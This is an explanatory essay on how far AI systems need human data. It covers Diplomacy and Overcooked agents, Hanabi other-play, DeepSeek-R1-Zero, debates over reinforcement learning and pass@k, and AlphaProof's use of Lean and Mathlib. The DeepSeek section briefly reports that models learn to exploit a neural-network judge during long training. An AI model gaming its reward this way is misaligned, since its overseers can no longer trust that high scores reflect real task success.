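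A strong penalty for departing from human play helps the program stay compatible with people, but it has to be weaker for the program to surpass them. If people choose an action only once in a million times, its score has to beat a common action's by about 14λ before the program prefers it, where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.2, that margin is 2.8, which is impossible when scores lie between 0 and 1, so the program would never use an excellent move that people had overlooked.

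### Diplodocus and Cicero

Diplodocus, the successor to DORA, uses both. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. It models the other players with a range of λ values, some close to ordinary human play and others stronger and less conventional. It chooses its own orders with a λ of only 0.0001, except on the first turn. It therefore predicts roughly human behaviour from others but can find a better response than a person would.

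The team ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and the people didn't know which player was the program. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27 and 26 per cent, while DORA averaged 13. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the tournament does not show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. But its lead over DORA is probably too large to be luck.

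DORA's 13 per cent was still close to the average for the six people in its games, which must have been about 14.5 per cent. Learning from scratch produced a mediocre but not useless player of the full game. Some of its weakness may have been unrelated to conventions. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. One wrote that DORA was bad at working with others but also made "easily avoidable blunders even when working alone". Another noticed that it did not account for vindictiveness and kept expecting a neighbour not to attack, apparently because attacking was not the neighbour's best move.

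The effect of the human data is clearer in a separate test among programs. A program that started from human games and then trained freely scored 15 per cent, hardly more than DORA's 13, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29 and 28. AlphaStar's developers had also found that starting from human play helped far less than staying close to it. The penalty for departing from human play mainly helped the program find good strategies in StarCraft, but in Diplomacy it also kept the program compatible with its partners. However, the test among programs favours Diplodocus, because all the opponents were built on human games and several used the same kind of penalty.

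Full Diplomacy adds private negotiation between the players. A program needs human data to negotiate with people in English, because there is no reason to expect programs that invent their own signals to end up with that language. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a program that used a language model trained on internet text and then on 12.9 million messages from games between people.

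Cicero's planner predicts what each player will do from the board and the conversations so far. Its value estimates come from self-play with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour. It chooses a move for itself and a helpful move for the player it is talking to, and the language model writes a message that fits both. For example, if the plan is to enter Bulgaria with Austria's support, the message might be a request for that support. Filters then discard messages that make no sense or contradict the plan. Expert players judged 93 per cent of the unfiltered messages consistent with the plan, compared with 76 per cent when the language model was given neither the plan nor the board.

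In 40 anonymous games in an online league, Cicero averaged more than twice the human players' average score and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game. Self-play helped it choose better moves than the people it had learned from, but it needed their language to persuade other players to cooperate with those moves.

### Cooking with strangers

Research on Overcooked, a simpler game, makes it doubtful that a program needs human data to work well with people, although the results for Diplomacy might suggest that it does. Two players share a small kitchen, where they put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. They get the same reward for each soup, so they have no reason to compete, but they easily get in each other's way.

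Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate them. Another program then practised with this imitation as its partner. When 60 people played with the programs, the one that had practised with the human imitation scored significantly better overall than programs that had trained only with each other, though in two kitchens it only matched the best of them. The self-taught programs had rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only one of the two pots, and waited for soup from it while their human partner was filling the other. In another they would walk only one way round the counter, and kept colliding with people until they gave way.

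Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, got better results by varying the artificial partners. They trained 32 programs separately through self-play, so that each could develop its own habits, and saved untrained, half-trained and fully trained versions of each. Another program then learned to cooperate with all 96 versions, which did not change, so it had to adapt to them. In a study with 114 people, it scored higher than a program that had trained with an imitation of people, and people preferred working with it.

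Without the half-trained and untrained partners, the program made 4.7 deliveries per game with a simulated human partner instead of 10.6. So variety in the partners' skill may have mattered more than variety in their conventions. People stand still much more than a fully trained program does, and a program trained only with experts hasn't learned to work with a partner who hesitates.

The comparison put human data at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the imitation of people had learned from half of only five recorded games per kitchen, about a third of what Carroll and colleagues used. Strouse and colleagues also tested their programs with a second imitation of people before choosing which to use in the study, so human data may have helped them make that choice. They suggest that combining varied partners with human-like ones might work better than using either alone. Still, their result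 shows that a program can learn to cooperate with people in a simple task without practising with them or with imitations of them.

Kitchens also leave less room for arbitrary conventions than Diplomacy does. There are only a few sensible ways to make soup, and 32 programs can probably discover most of them. People's preferences are harder to cover with a set of practice partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. A program trained by the method of Strouse and colleagues adds onions anyway, which ruins the soup. Its practice partners were all trained to get the highest score, so it had never played with one that had other preferences.

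### Removing arbitrary signals in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players can see everyone's cards but their own. They give each other hints about colours and numbers, and try to build five stacks of cards in the right order for a maximum of 25 points. Programs trained by self-play get very high scores when playing with copies of themselves, partly by inventing codes. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), a hint of "blue" means "play the first card from the left", which a human partner could not guess.

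*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced *other-play*, a training method that prevents such codes without using human games. Swapping the colours leaves Hanabi unchanged, so during training the method secretly relabels them for one partner, and a hint of "blue" may arrive as "red". A code that depends on a particular colour then fails, and the program has to find signals that work under all 120 possible relabellings.

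Knowing which choices are interchangeable can help strangers cooperate without a shared convention. Suppose two players each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for any of nine identical levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play will settle on one of the nine, but two programs trained separately will probably settle on different ones. A program that knows the nine are interchangeable can match a stranger on them only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11, so it does better to choose the tenth.

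*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports that other-play also improved scores with people. But someone has to tell the program which parts of the game are interchangeable, and working this out automatically can require an enormous amount of computing. Cui and colleagues instead trained a series of programs, each of which learned to play with the one before it, and got competitive results when pairing them with a human-like program. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn a broader set of interchangeable strategies from the game itself.

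These methods remove conventions that a stranger couldn't guess, but they can't supply the ones people already have. In the corridor, left and right are interchangeable, so other-play can do no better than pick a side at random on a first meeting. But a program that had seen a few pedestrians in a country where everyone keeps right would almost always pass safely.

### Unfamiliar partners in 2025 and 2026

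Recent work has mostly looked for more varied training or for ways to adapt during play. Carroll and colleagues had suspected that training a program in many kitchens would force it to learn more general habits, which might also suit people. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) note that self-play across many environments does carry over better to new people and new surroundings. They also varied the partners and report the best results among the methods they compared. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that varied partners alone often aren't enough. They block off parts of the game during training, which exposes the program to many kinds of imperfect partner, and report strong results with people.

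A program can also learn about its partner while they play. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), 119 people played an Overcooked-style game with three programs in turn. The program that worked out its partner's strategy and adjusted to it scored significantly higher than the other two. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), Yang, Jeong and colleagues extended this idea to partners who are sometimes out of sight, and their tests also included people.

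*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives programs something in common to coordinate on by encouraging them to attend to the same conspicuous objects, much as people follow each other's gaze. This improved cooperation with unfamiliar partners. The method could work without human data wherever the surroundings make one choice stand out, like the odd lever, but it would not help with a convention that has no visible sign.

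These results strengthen the case that people and programs can cooperate in simple tasks without many human examples. They are much weaker evidence about tasks that depend on language or on a long history of shared habits, because the programs mostly had to beat other programs in small games and none had to persuade anyone in English.

### What a partner has to supply

Suppose that working with people in some field depends on 20 independent conventions, each a choice between two equally good options. A program that makes these choices on its own will match people on all 20 about one time in a million. Greater intelligence doesn't improve these odds, because reasoning can't reveal which of two equally good options people chose. But the missing information is only 20 bits, and the program could learn it by watching people for a while. A language has far more conventions, which is one reason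 Cicero needed millions of messages while the Overcooked programs needed few human games or none.

This strongly supports the communication claim. A system that works with people has to learn their arbitrary conventions from them, either from recordings used in training or from the people it meets afterwards. The Overcooked results suggest that it may not need many of their other concepts.

Negotiating and teaching are intellectual work too, so a system that couldn't do them would not be superhuman across the whole range. This supports the necessity claim, but only for work that involves people. Lacking human conventions would not stop a self-taught system from surpassing people at physics or engineering. Nor would self-taught systems need human conventions to cooperate with each other. In the games with six DORAs, SearchBot, which had learned from people, scored 1.1 per cent because it didn't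 know the DORAs' conventions.

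## Language models: reinforcement learning on top of human text

Cicero learned English from people and then improved its play through practice. Developers train today's language models in a similar order, pretraining them on human text and then using reinforcement learning. The gains from reinforcement learning can be very large, but researchers disagree about where they come from. It may create abilities that the base model lacked, in which case human text could be little more than a starting point. Or it may only help the model use what it had already learned from people more reliably.

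### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a model can improve through practice without being explicitly taught to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The team started from a base model with 671 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text from web pages and e-books. Developers usually then train such a model on worked solutions. The team skipped this step because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

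The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program gave each answer two equally weighted rewards. One was for accuracy, which the program checked by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the model's code on test cases. The other was for format, which required the model to put its reasoning and its answer between set markers. No person or neural network judged the reasoning itself. Guo and colleagues had found that a model learns to exploit a neural network judge during long training.

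Training then compared the 16 answers with one another. If an answer earned reward r, its *advantage* was

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Leave format aside and suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, none of them differs from the mean, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. The method therefore works only on questions that the model can already answer now and then.

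A small penalty kept the model close to a reference model, as in AlphaStar and Diplodocus. But the team replaced the reference with the model's latest version every 400 steps, so the model could move far from human text over the 10,400 steps of training.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. Both scores are well above the average for human competitors. The model's answers grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. It suddenly began to write "wait" much more often at one point in training when it reconsidered a step.

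DeepSeek-R1-Zero's name recalls AlphaGo Zero, and the two had a similar amount of practice. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training, and AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games before it beat AlphaGo Lee. But AlphaGo Zero started from random play, while R1-Zero started from a model pretrained on text. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of reasoning. This let the base model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. Some of the web pages in the pretraining text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned some of its reasoning from another AI.

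R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one piece of reasoning. Most of its pretraining text was in these two languages, and neither of its rewards favored keeping to one. For the later model DeepSeek-R1, the team added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. This is a small example of the communication claim, because rewarding correct answers did not by itself make the reasoning easy for people to follow.

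DeepSeek-R1 also learned from thousands of examples written in a conversational style. An early version built on these examples scored 71.7 per cent on a test of following instructions, compared with 46.6 for R1-Zero, but only 59.0 on AIME. After more training on examples and more reinforcement learning, the finished model scored 83.3 on instructions and 79.8 on AIME. It was much better than R1-Zero at competitive programming, but R1-Zero did better on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, by 88.1 to 78.8. The examples clearly helped the model deal with people. Their effect on its problem-solving is harder to judge, because the finished model also had additional training on code and other tasks.

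### What "zero data" leaves out

R1-Zero practised on questions with known answers, which somebody had to collect. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model set its own problems instead. Each problem asks the model to predict what a short Python program will print, find an input that makes a program produce a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answer, so nobody has to write a solution.

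The same model proposes and solves the problems, and it earns rewards for both. The reward for proposing a problem is the share of attempts on which the model fails to solve it, except that a problem it never solves earns nothing. If the model tries a problem eight times, the reward is 0.875 if it succeeds once and zero if it succeeds every time. This encourages the model to propose hard problems that it can sometimes solve, which give reinforcement learning both successes and failures to compare.

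After this training, a model with 7 billion parameters improved by 10.9 points on average in mathematics, although it had practised only on code. A version that had seen more code in pretraining improved by 15.2 points. The method's average score over coding and mathematics was 1.8 points higher than that of earlier models that had practised on tens of thousands of human-selected problems.

"Zero data" means that the team supplied no outside questions, answers or worked solutions during this last stage of training. But the model had already learned from human text and code in pretraining, and people had designed Python, written its interpreter and chosen the three kinds of problem. The interpreter plays much the same role as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero had no equivalent of the pretraining.

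The results suggest that pretraining mattered a great deal. The version pretrained on more code started 3.6 points behind the ordinary one in mathematics and finished 0.7 ahead. Larger models also gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Zhao and colleagues did not train a network from random weights. Such a network, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, would write any particular ten-token line of code about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, so it would take an extremely long time to generate a useful problem to train on.

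### Counting what a model can solve

To find out whether practice creates new abilities, researchers often use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Researchers average this over all the problems in a test. The average measures how reliable the model is when k is 1, and how many problems it can solve at all when k is in the hundreds.

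Suppose a base model solves each of two problems, A and B, 10 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 90 per cent of the time and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 45 per cent of the problems on average, and the base model solves 10 per cent. With 64 attempts at each, the trained model is almost certain to solve A but still can't solve B, so its average is 50 per cent, while the base model's is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or about 99.9 per cent. The base model has the higher average from seven attempts onward.

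In practice nobody knows p. Researchers collect n answers, count the c that are correct, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k would include at least one of these:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs exclude it, so pass@2 is 0.5.

Yue, Chen and colleagues found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that many real models behave like the one in the example. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

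| Training | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled the model's accuracy on a single attempt but hardly changed the number of problems it could solve within 256 attempts. After that, it kept improving on the problems it trained on but gained only about 3 points on new ones. It also lost the ability to solve about 36 of the 821 new problems within 256 attempts. This loss was much smaller than the gain in reliability, and most of it came while further training was barely improving the model's accuracy on new problems.

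Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, in visual reasoning problems, and with six reinforcement-learning algorithms. On AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 problems and no others. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers on two of the problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning came from the base model and stayed within its limits.

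They contrast this with AlphaGo Zero, which kept improving without such a limit. A language model has far more possible actions than a Go program, so it can't explore usefully without what it learned in pretraining. But pretraining also determines what the model tries. Answers that depart from human text are usually nonsense and earn no reward, so training tends to strengthen what the model already does. Those who oppose building on human knowledge expect human data to hold systems back in this way later on.

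Lucky guesses could account for some of the correct answers. Every answer on AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem would have about a 64 per cent chance of including the right answer at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had found at least one valid solution to five of six such AIME problems, and the trained model to four of six. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

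### ProRL

The strongest objection to Yue and colleagues came from Liu and colleagues (2025), whose ProRL project at Nvidia ran reinforcement learning for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. They reported that this training could extend a model's abilities, especially on tasks where the starting model was weak. They argued that other researchers had seen little expansion because their tests covered mathematics and programming, which the base models had already learned well.

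*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested the ProRL models question by question, with up to thousands of attempts at each. Four of the eight researchers had also worked on ProRL. The starting model was small and had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the test doesn't show what practice adds to human text alone. Out of 3,404 questions, the starting model and the second version of ProRL both solved the same 2,388 at least once. The ProRL model alone solved another 48, and the starting model alone solved another 175.

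Some of the apparent gains came from solving problems more reliably. On hard graph-colouring problems, in which no two connected points may share a colour, an earlier ProRL model succeeded 96 per cent of the time on one attempt, against 12 per cent for the starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every problem. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model scored 28 per cent on one attempt and the starting model 4 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model was ahead, at 40 per cent to 30.

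The comparison of 48 gains with 175 losses probably makes ProRL look worse than it is. The starting model solved 93.3 per cent of AIME 2024 in 8,192 attempts, compared with 83.3 per cent for ProRL. But random guessing would almost certainly produce every correct answer at least once in that many attempts. Guessing could also help with counting legs, where the answer is also a number. Wu and colleagues found that some trained models give a narrower range of final answers, and a model that has stopped making wild guesses will lose some problems on this measure without reasoning any worse. ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts on tasks such as colouring a graph with 20 points, where a lucky guess is much less likely. So practice seems to have made a few kinds of problem solvable in a realistic number of attempts, though most of its effect was on problems the starting model could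 already solve.

The phrase "already in the base model" is also imprecise, because a language model normally gives every possible sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability, as Wu and colleagues point out. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network gave some probability to every legal move, but it didn't yet know how to play Go. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in a billion to one in two, the model has, for practical purposes, gained a new ability. But Yue and colleagues found that the base model's chance was usually much better than one in a billion, often good enough to succeed within a few hundred attempts.

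Learning from a stronger model's solutions seems to expand the set of problems a model can solve more reliably than reinforcement learning does. Yue and colleagues tested a model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and found that it solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Wu and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning on the same model and problems. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of problems the model could solve on four of six tests, while imitation never did. This supports a broader form of the efficiency claim, in which the teacher may be a person or a machine.

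### The evidence from 2026

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the small gain in range from practice to problems on which every attempt fails. The model most needs a new way of reasoning on these problems, but it has no successful attempts to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 answers will contain a correct one only about 1.6 per cent of the time. A *curriculum*, which presents problems in a helpful order, may build up the missing skills first. According to the paper's title, this can take a model beyond what its base model can do. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards are especially rare when a model has never encountered a subject or style of reasoning, which is where it has inherited least from human text.

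Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, then tested it on 120 AIME problems from four years. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solved 19.8 per cent and the base model 10.3 per cent. With 256 attempts, the two were nearly level, at 61.4 and 61.6 per cent.

They then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions changed only about 4 per cent of tokens but recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35 per cent alone. Most of the benefit came from later choices, many of which look like ordinary changes of wording.

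These few tokens can have a large effect because the base model continues from each of them. In one answer, the trained model's "Wait" led to a check for double-counting and then to the correct result. But when Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rule to insert "Wait" into the base model's answers, accuracy fell from 10 to 4.5 per cent. The trained model had learned when a pause was useful, which the fixed rule did not take into account.

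The mixed system also solved 67.5 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, about 6 points more than the trained model. It beat the base model by a similar margin, but that difference could be due to chance. The system needs a lot of compute because it runs both models for every token. Still, the result suggests that reliability doesn't require a loss of range, since the trained model's choices were useful even when the base model wrote most of the text.

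These experiments support the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes better use of what a model learned in pretraining. But the models were small (1 to 32 billion parameters), and most were trained on short problems where they could not act and see the result. Yue and colleagues suggest that better exploration and longer interaction with an environment might lead to new kinds of reasoning. Their results apply to the methods of 2025 and do not establish a general limit on reinforcement learning.

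### Habits that practice needs

Gandhi and colleagues (2025) studied what a base model must already do for reinforcement learning to improve it. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 3 billion parameters, with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved far more. Even before this training, it often checked its results, abandoned failed attempts, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target, while Llama rarely did any of these things.

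Llama caught up with Qwen when the team first trained it on examples that showed these habits. This worked even when the answers in the examples were wrong, so the benefit evidently didn't come from copying correct solutions. Llama also caught up after further pretraining on mathematical text that the team had selected and rewritten to emphasise the habits.

So a model may sometimes need working habits from people more than it needs facts. Once it occasionally checks an answer, reinforcement learning can reward the checks that lead to success. Zhang and colleagues note that other researchers have similarly concluded that training mainly teaches models when to use habits they already have. But an experiment with one game and two small models can't show that the habits have to come from people. With enough practice, Llama might have found them by chance, and a different system might learn to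 check its work by playing games or writing programs.

### Pretraining on something other than language

Some of what a model learns from human text may not depend on people. To predict a sentence, a model has to keep track of words that belong together even when many others come between them. It can practise this on a *formal language*, a set of strings that follow exact rules, such as sequences of brackets that must close in the right order.

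In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on formal languages before natural text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way predicted text as accurately as one trained only on about 1.6 billion tokens of natural language, but used a third fewer training tokens. The formal languages that helped most contained nested structures like those in human sentences.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports a similar result with cellular automata, grids in which each cell changes according to the state of its neighbours. Small neural networks supplied the rules, and a language model learned to predict how the grids would change. It then learned from natural text up to 1.6 times as fast. At that rate, it would need about 38 per cent less text to reach the same level.

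These substantial savings show that a computer can generate some of the experience that a language model normally gets from human writing. But both groups still had to train their models on text afterwards. Sequences of brackets don't contain English words or facts about the world, such as that nardoo is poisonous. The savings may also shrink in larger models. DeepSeek's base model learned from more than 9,000 times as much text as the formal-language experiment, and a small head start could matter much less over such a long training run.

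### Scoring the 2008 debate again

After OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in 2023, commentators revisited the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky to see whose predictions had held up. Yudkowsky won easily on Cyc. Hanson did better on how AI would develop, because he had expected different groups to settle on similar designs and benefit from one another's improvements. Most large language models now use the same basic network design, and researchers can often apply an improvement in one system to another.

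Hanson also got credit for stressing computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as smart as a person's, but language models improved largely as developers used more hardware. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from a description of today's algorithms than from today's chips. This is hard to settle because both were necessary and nobody has tested it.

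Human content was harder to score. Those who thought GPT-4 was the best evidence gave the point to Hanson, because OpenAI had trained it on a large part of what people have written. Those who gave more weight to AlphaGo Zero could still favour Yudkowsky. At least one scorer wrongly counted Dota 2 as another game that required human data, though OpenAI Five never trained on human games.

Yudkowsky later argued that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, also supported him, because a fairly simple network had learned to do many different things. A commentator searched the debate for a clear prediction of this and found none. Some readers concluded that both men had been too vague for anyone to declare a winner.

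DeepSeek-R1-Zero became good at mathematics through a simple reinforcement learning method that used no worked solutions, much as Yudkowsky might have hoped. But it had first learned from trillions of words of the content that Hanson considered essential, so it would not have settled their disagreement either.

### How a pupil can surpass its teachers

A model that depends heavily on human text may still surpass human ability. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a model could learn people's general ways of thinking and then apply them faster and with fewer mistakes. A student can also combine a teacher's techniques in ways the teacher never tried.

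This could happen without any new technique. Suppose that 60 per cent of people answer a certain kind of question correctly and the rest make many different mistakes. A model that copied them exactly would be right 60 per cent of the time, but if it always chose the most common answer, it would be right every time. R1-Zero improved in a similar way when it took the most common of its 16 answers. This doesn't help when most people make the same mistake. The model then needs an outside check, such as a test of its code or, in mathematics, a proof that a computer can verify.

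The finding that reinforcement learning mostly keeps a model within its base model's range doesn't rule out superhuman ability. That range comes from the writing of millions of people, and no one person can draw on all of it. A model that reliably found the best idea in that range could outdo each of those people.

The website also cites AlphaGo, but AlphaGo learned from playing against itself as well as from human games, so its success doesn't show that predicting human behaviour is enough.

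The site's main argument for prediction uses the example of Tycho Brahe, a sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets but never discovered the laws of their motion. Imagine a model that has read only texts written before 1601 and has to predict the next position of Mars in Brahe's journal. Training would reward it for getting closer to the real position, so it might have to work out a law that Brahe himself didn't know. Human writing is full of such measurements, and learning to predict them means learning about the world as well as about the writers. Researchers have begun to train models only on old texts, which could eventually let them run a test like this.

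The argument shows that human text doesn't, in principle, limit what a model can learn, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will find the law. The model may learn a shortcut that predicts the motion of Mars very well without any general idea of how planets move. The website itself mentions experiments in which language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Such a model might match Brahe's whole journal yet fail to predict the path of a new comet.

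## Formal mathematics: a case both sides claim

In formal mathematics, a computer can check the reasoning as well as the answer, so a program can practise without a human judge. People who favour learning from scratch see this as their best case outside games. But the programs that have succeeded started from definitions and problems that people had developed over centuries, so those who think AI needs human knowledge also cite them as evidence.

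### How a proof assistant works

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, the proof assistant used for most of the results below, a statement works like a specification, and a proof is an object that meets it. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", a user writes a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. A small central program, the *kernel*, checks that the function meets the specification.

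People rarely write these objects directly. They enter commands called *tactics*, and after each one Lean shows what they still have to prove. For example, to show that there is a prime number larger than n, someone can start by letting p be the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. If p were no larger than n, it would divide n! and therefore 1, which is impossible. Defining p takes one line because Mathlib, a collaborative library for Lean, already defines factorials and smallest prime factors.

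Polu (2022) compared formal mathematics to a game, because a computer can check whether an attempt has succeeded. The supply of verifiable rewards is therefore practically unlimited, since anyone can write down a new statement and nobody needs to know the answer in advance. Lucky guesses complicate tests of language models, but they don't work here because the proof checker, Lean, verifies every step.

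However, a failed proof attempt is less informative than a lost game of Go, because it doesn't show whether the statement is false or the program just hasn't found the proof. Mathematics also has no equivalent of Go's opening position, from which every game follows, so somebody has to supply statements worth trying to prove.

### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind program modelled on AlphaZero. Given what remains to be proved, its 3-billion-parameter network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will take. A tree search like AlphaGo Zero's then tries the suggestions in Lean.

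The program loses one point for each tactic it uses, so shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits the problem into two parts that need three and five more tactics, only the longer part counts, and the program loses five points instead of eight. This encourages it to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.

The network had already learned a great deal from people before it began to practise.

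| Stage | Material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Public code and mathematical text | About 300 billion tokens, repeated about 50 times |
| Imitation | Steps from human proofs in Mathlib | About 300,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | Lean statements translated from about 1 million human problems | About 80 million |
| Extra training for one hard problem | Machine-made variants of that problem | Hundreds of thousands |

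People have written very few maths problems in Lean, so the team trained a language model to translate them. Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand. The model then translated problems that already had a trusted translation, and a fast version of AlphaProof tried to prove that the model's translation was equivalent to the trusted one. When it succeeded, the team added the example to the model's training data. The finished model correctly translated 60 per cent of 50 Olympiad problems on its first try.

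The translator's mistakes were still useful. If it leaves out the condition that a number must be positive, the resulting statement may be false, but AlphaProof can practise by disproving it. During reinforcement learning, AlphaProof was randomly assigned to prove or disprove each statement, and the network learned only from successful attempts. Even at this stage, a tenth of its training examples came from Mathlib.

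For a very hard problem, AlphaProof can train again on that problem alone. A language model, guided by 791 examples, writes simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof practises on these along with the original. On past Olympiad problems other than geometry, it solved 43.7 per cent with 12 TPU-hours of search per problem, and 58.3 per cent with 500 TPU-days of extra training. The extra training used a thousand times as much computing to solve about 15 percentage points more of the problems, but it enabled AlphaProof to solve the hardest ones.

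At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean. Four of these asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini, Google's language model, suggested hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then proved three of the five, after two or three days of extra training on each, including the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. It failed on both problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two programs scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

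Other Lean programs soon did better. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), one called Aristotle reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad, and two others solved all 12 problems in that year's Putnam competition for undergraduates.

### What the library contributes

David Silver, who worked on AlphaProof, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, cite the program as a success of learning from experience instead of human data. Their argument is good, because nobody supplied proofs for the 80 million statements AlphaProof practised on, and practice took it far beyond what it could do by imitating Mathlib.

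But the measurements begin with a network that had already learned from human mathematics and human proofs, so they show what experience added to that knowledge and leave open what it could have achieved alone. DeepMind also used more computing to translate the human problems, about 100,000 TPU-days, than to practise on them with reinforcement learning, which took about 80,000. Imitating Mathlib took about 10.

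In Lean, the equivalent of the rules of Go is the system's logic and three standard axioms, which are short. Everything in Mathlib follows from them, so the program could in principle have derived the library's facts itself. Mathlib adds to these rules the definitions and theorems that people found worth keeping.

Definitions save a lot of work. Suppose each of twenty definitions uses the previous one twice, and the first uses some basic notion twice. Written out in full, the twentieth definition would mention the basic notion about a million times. A program without definitions would have to search for proofs among expressions of that size. So any strong prover probably needs a library of concepts, though it might be able to build its own.

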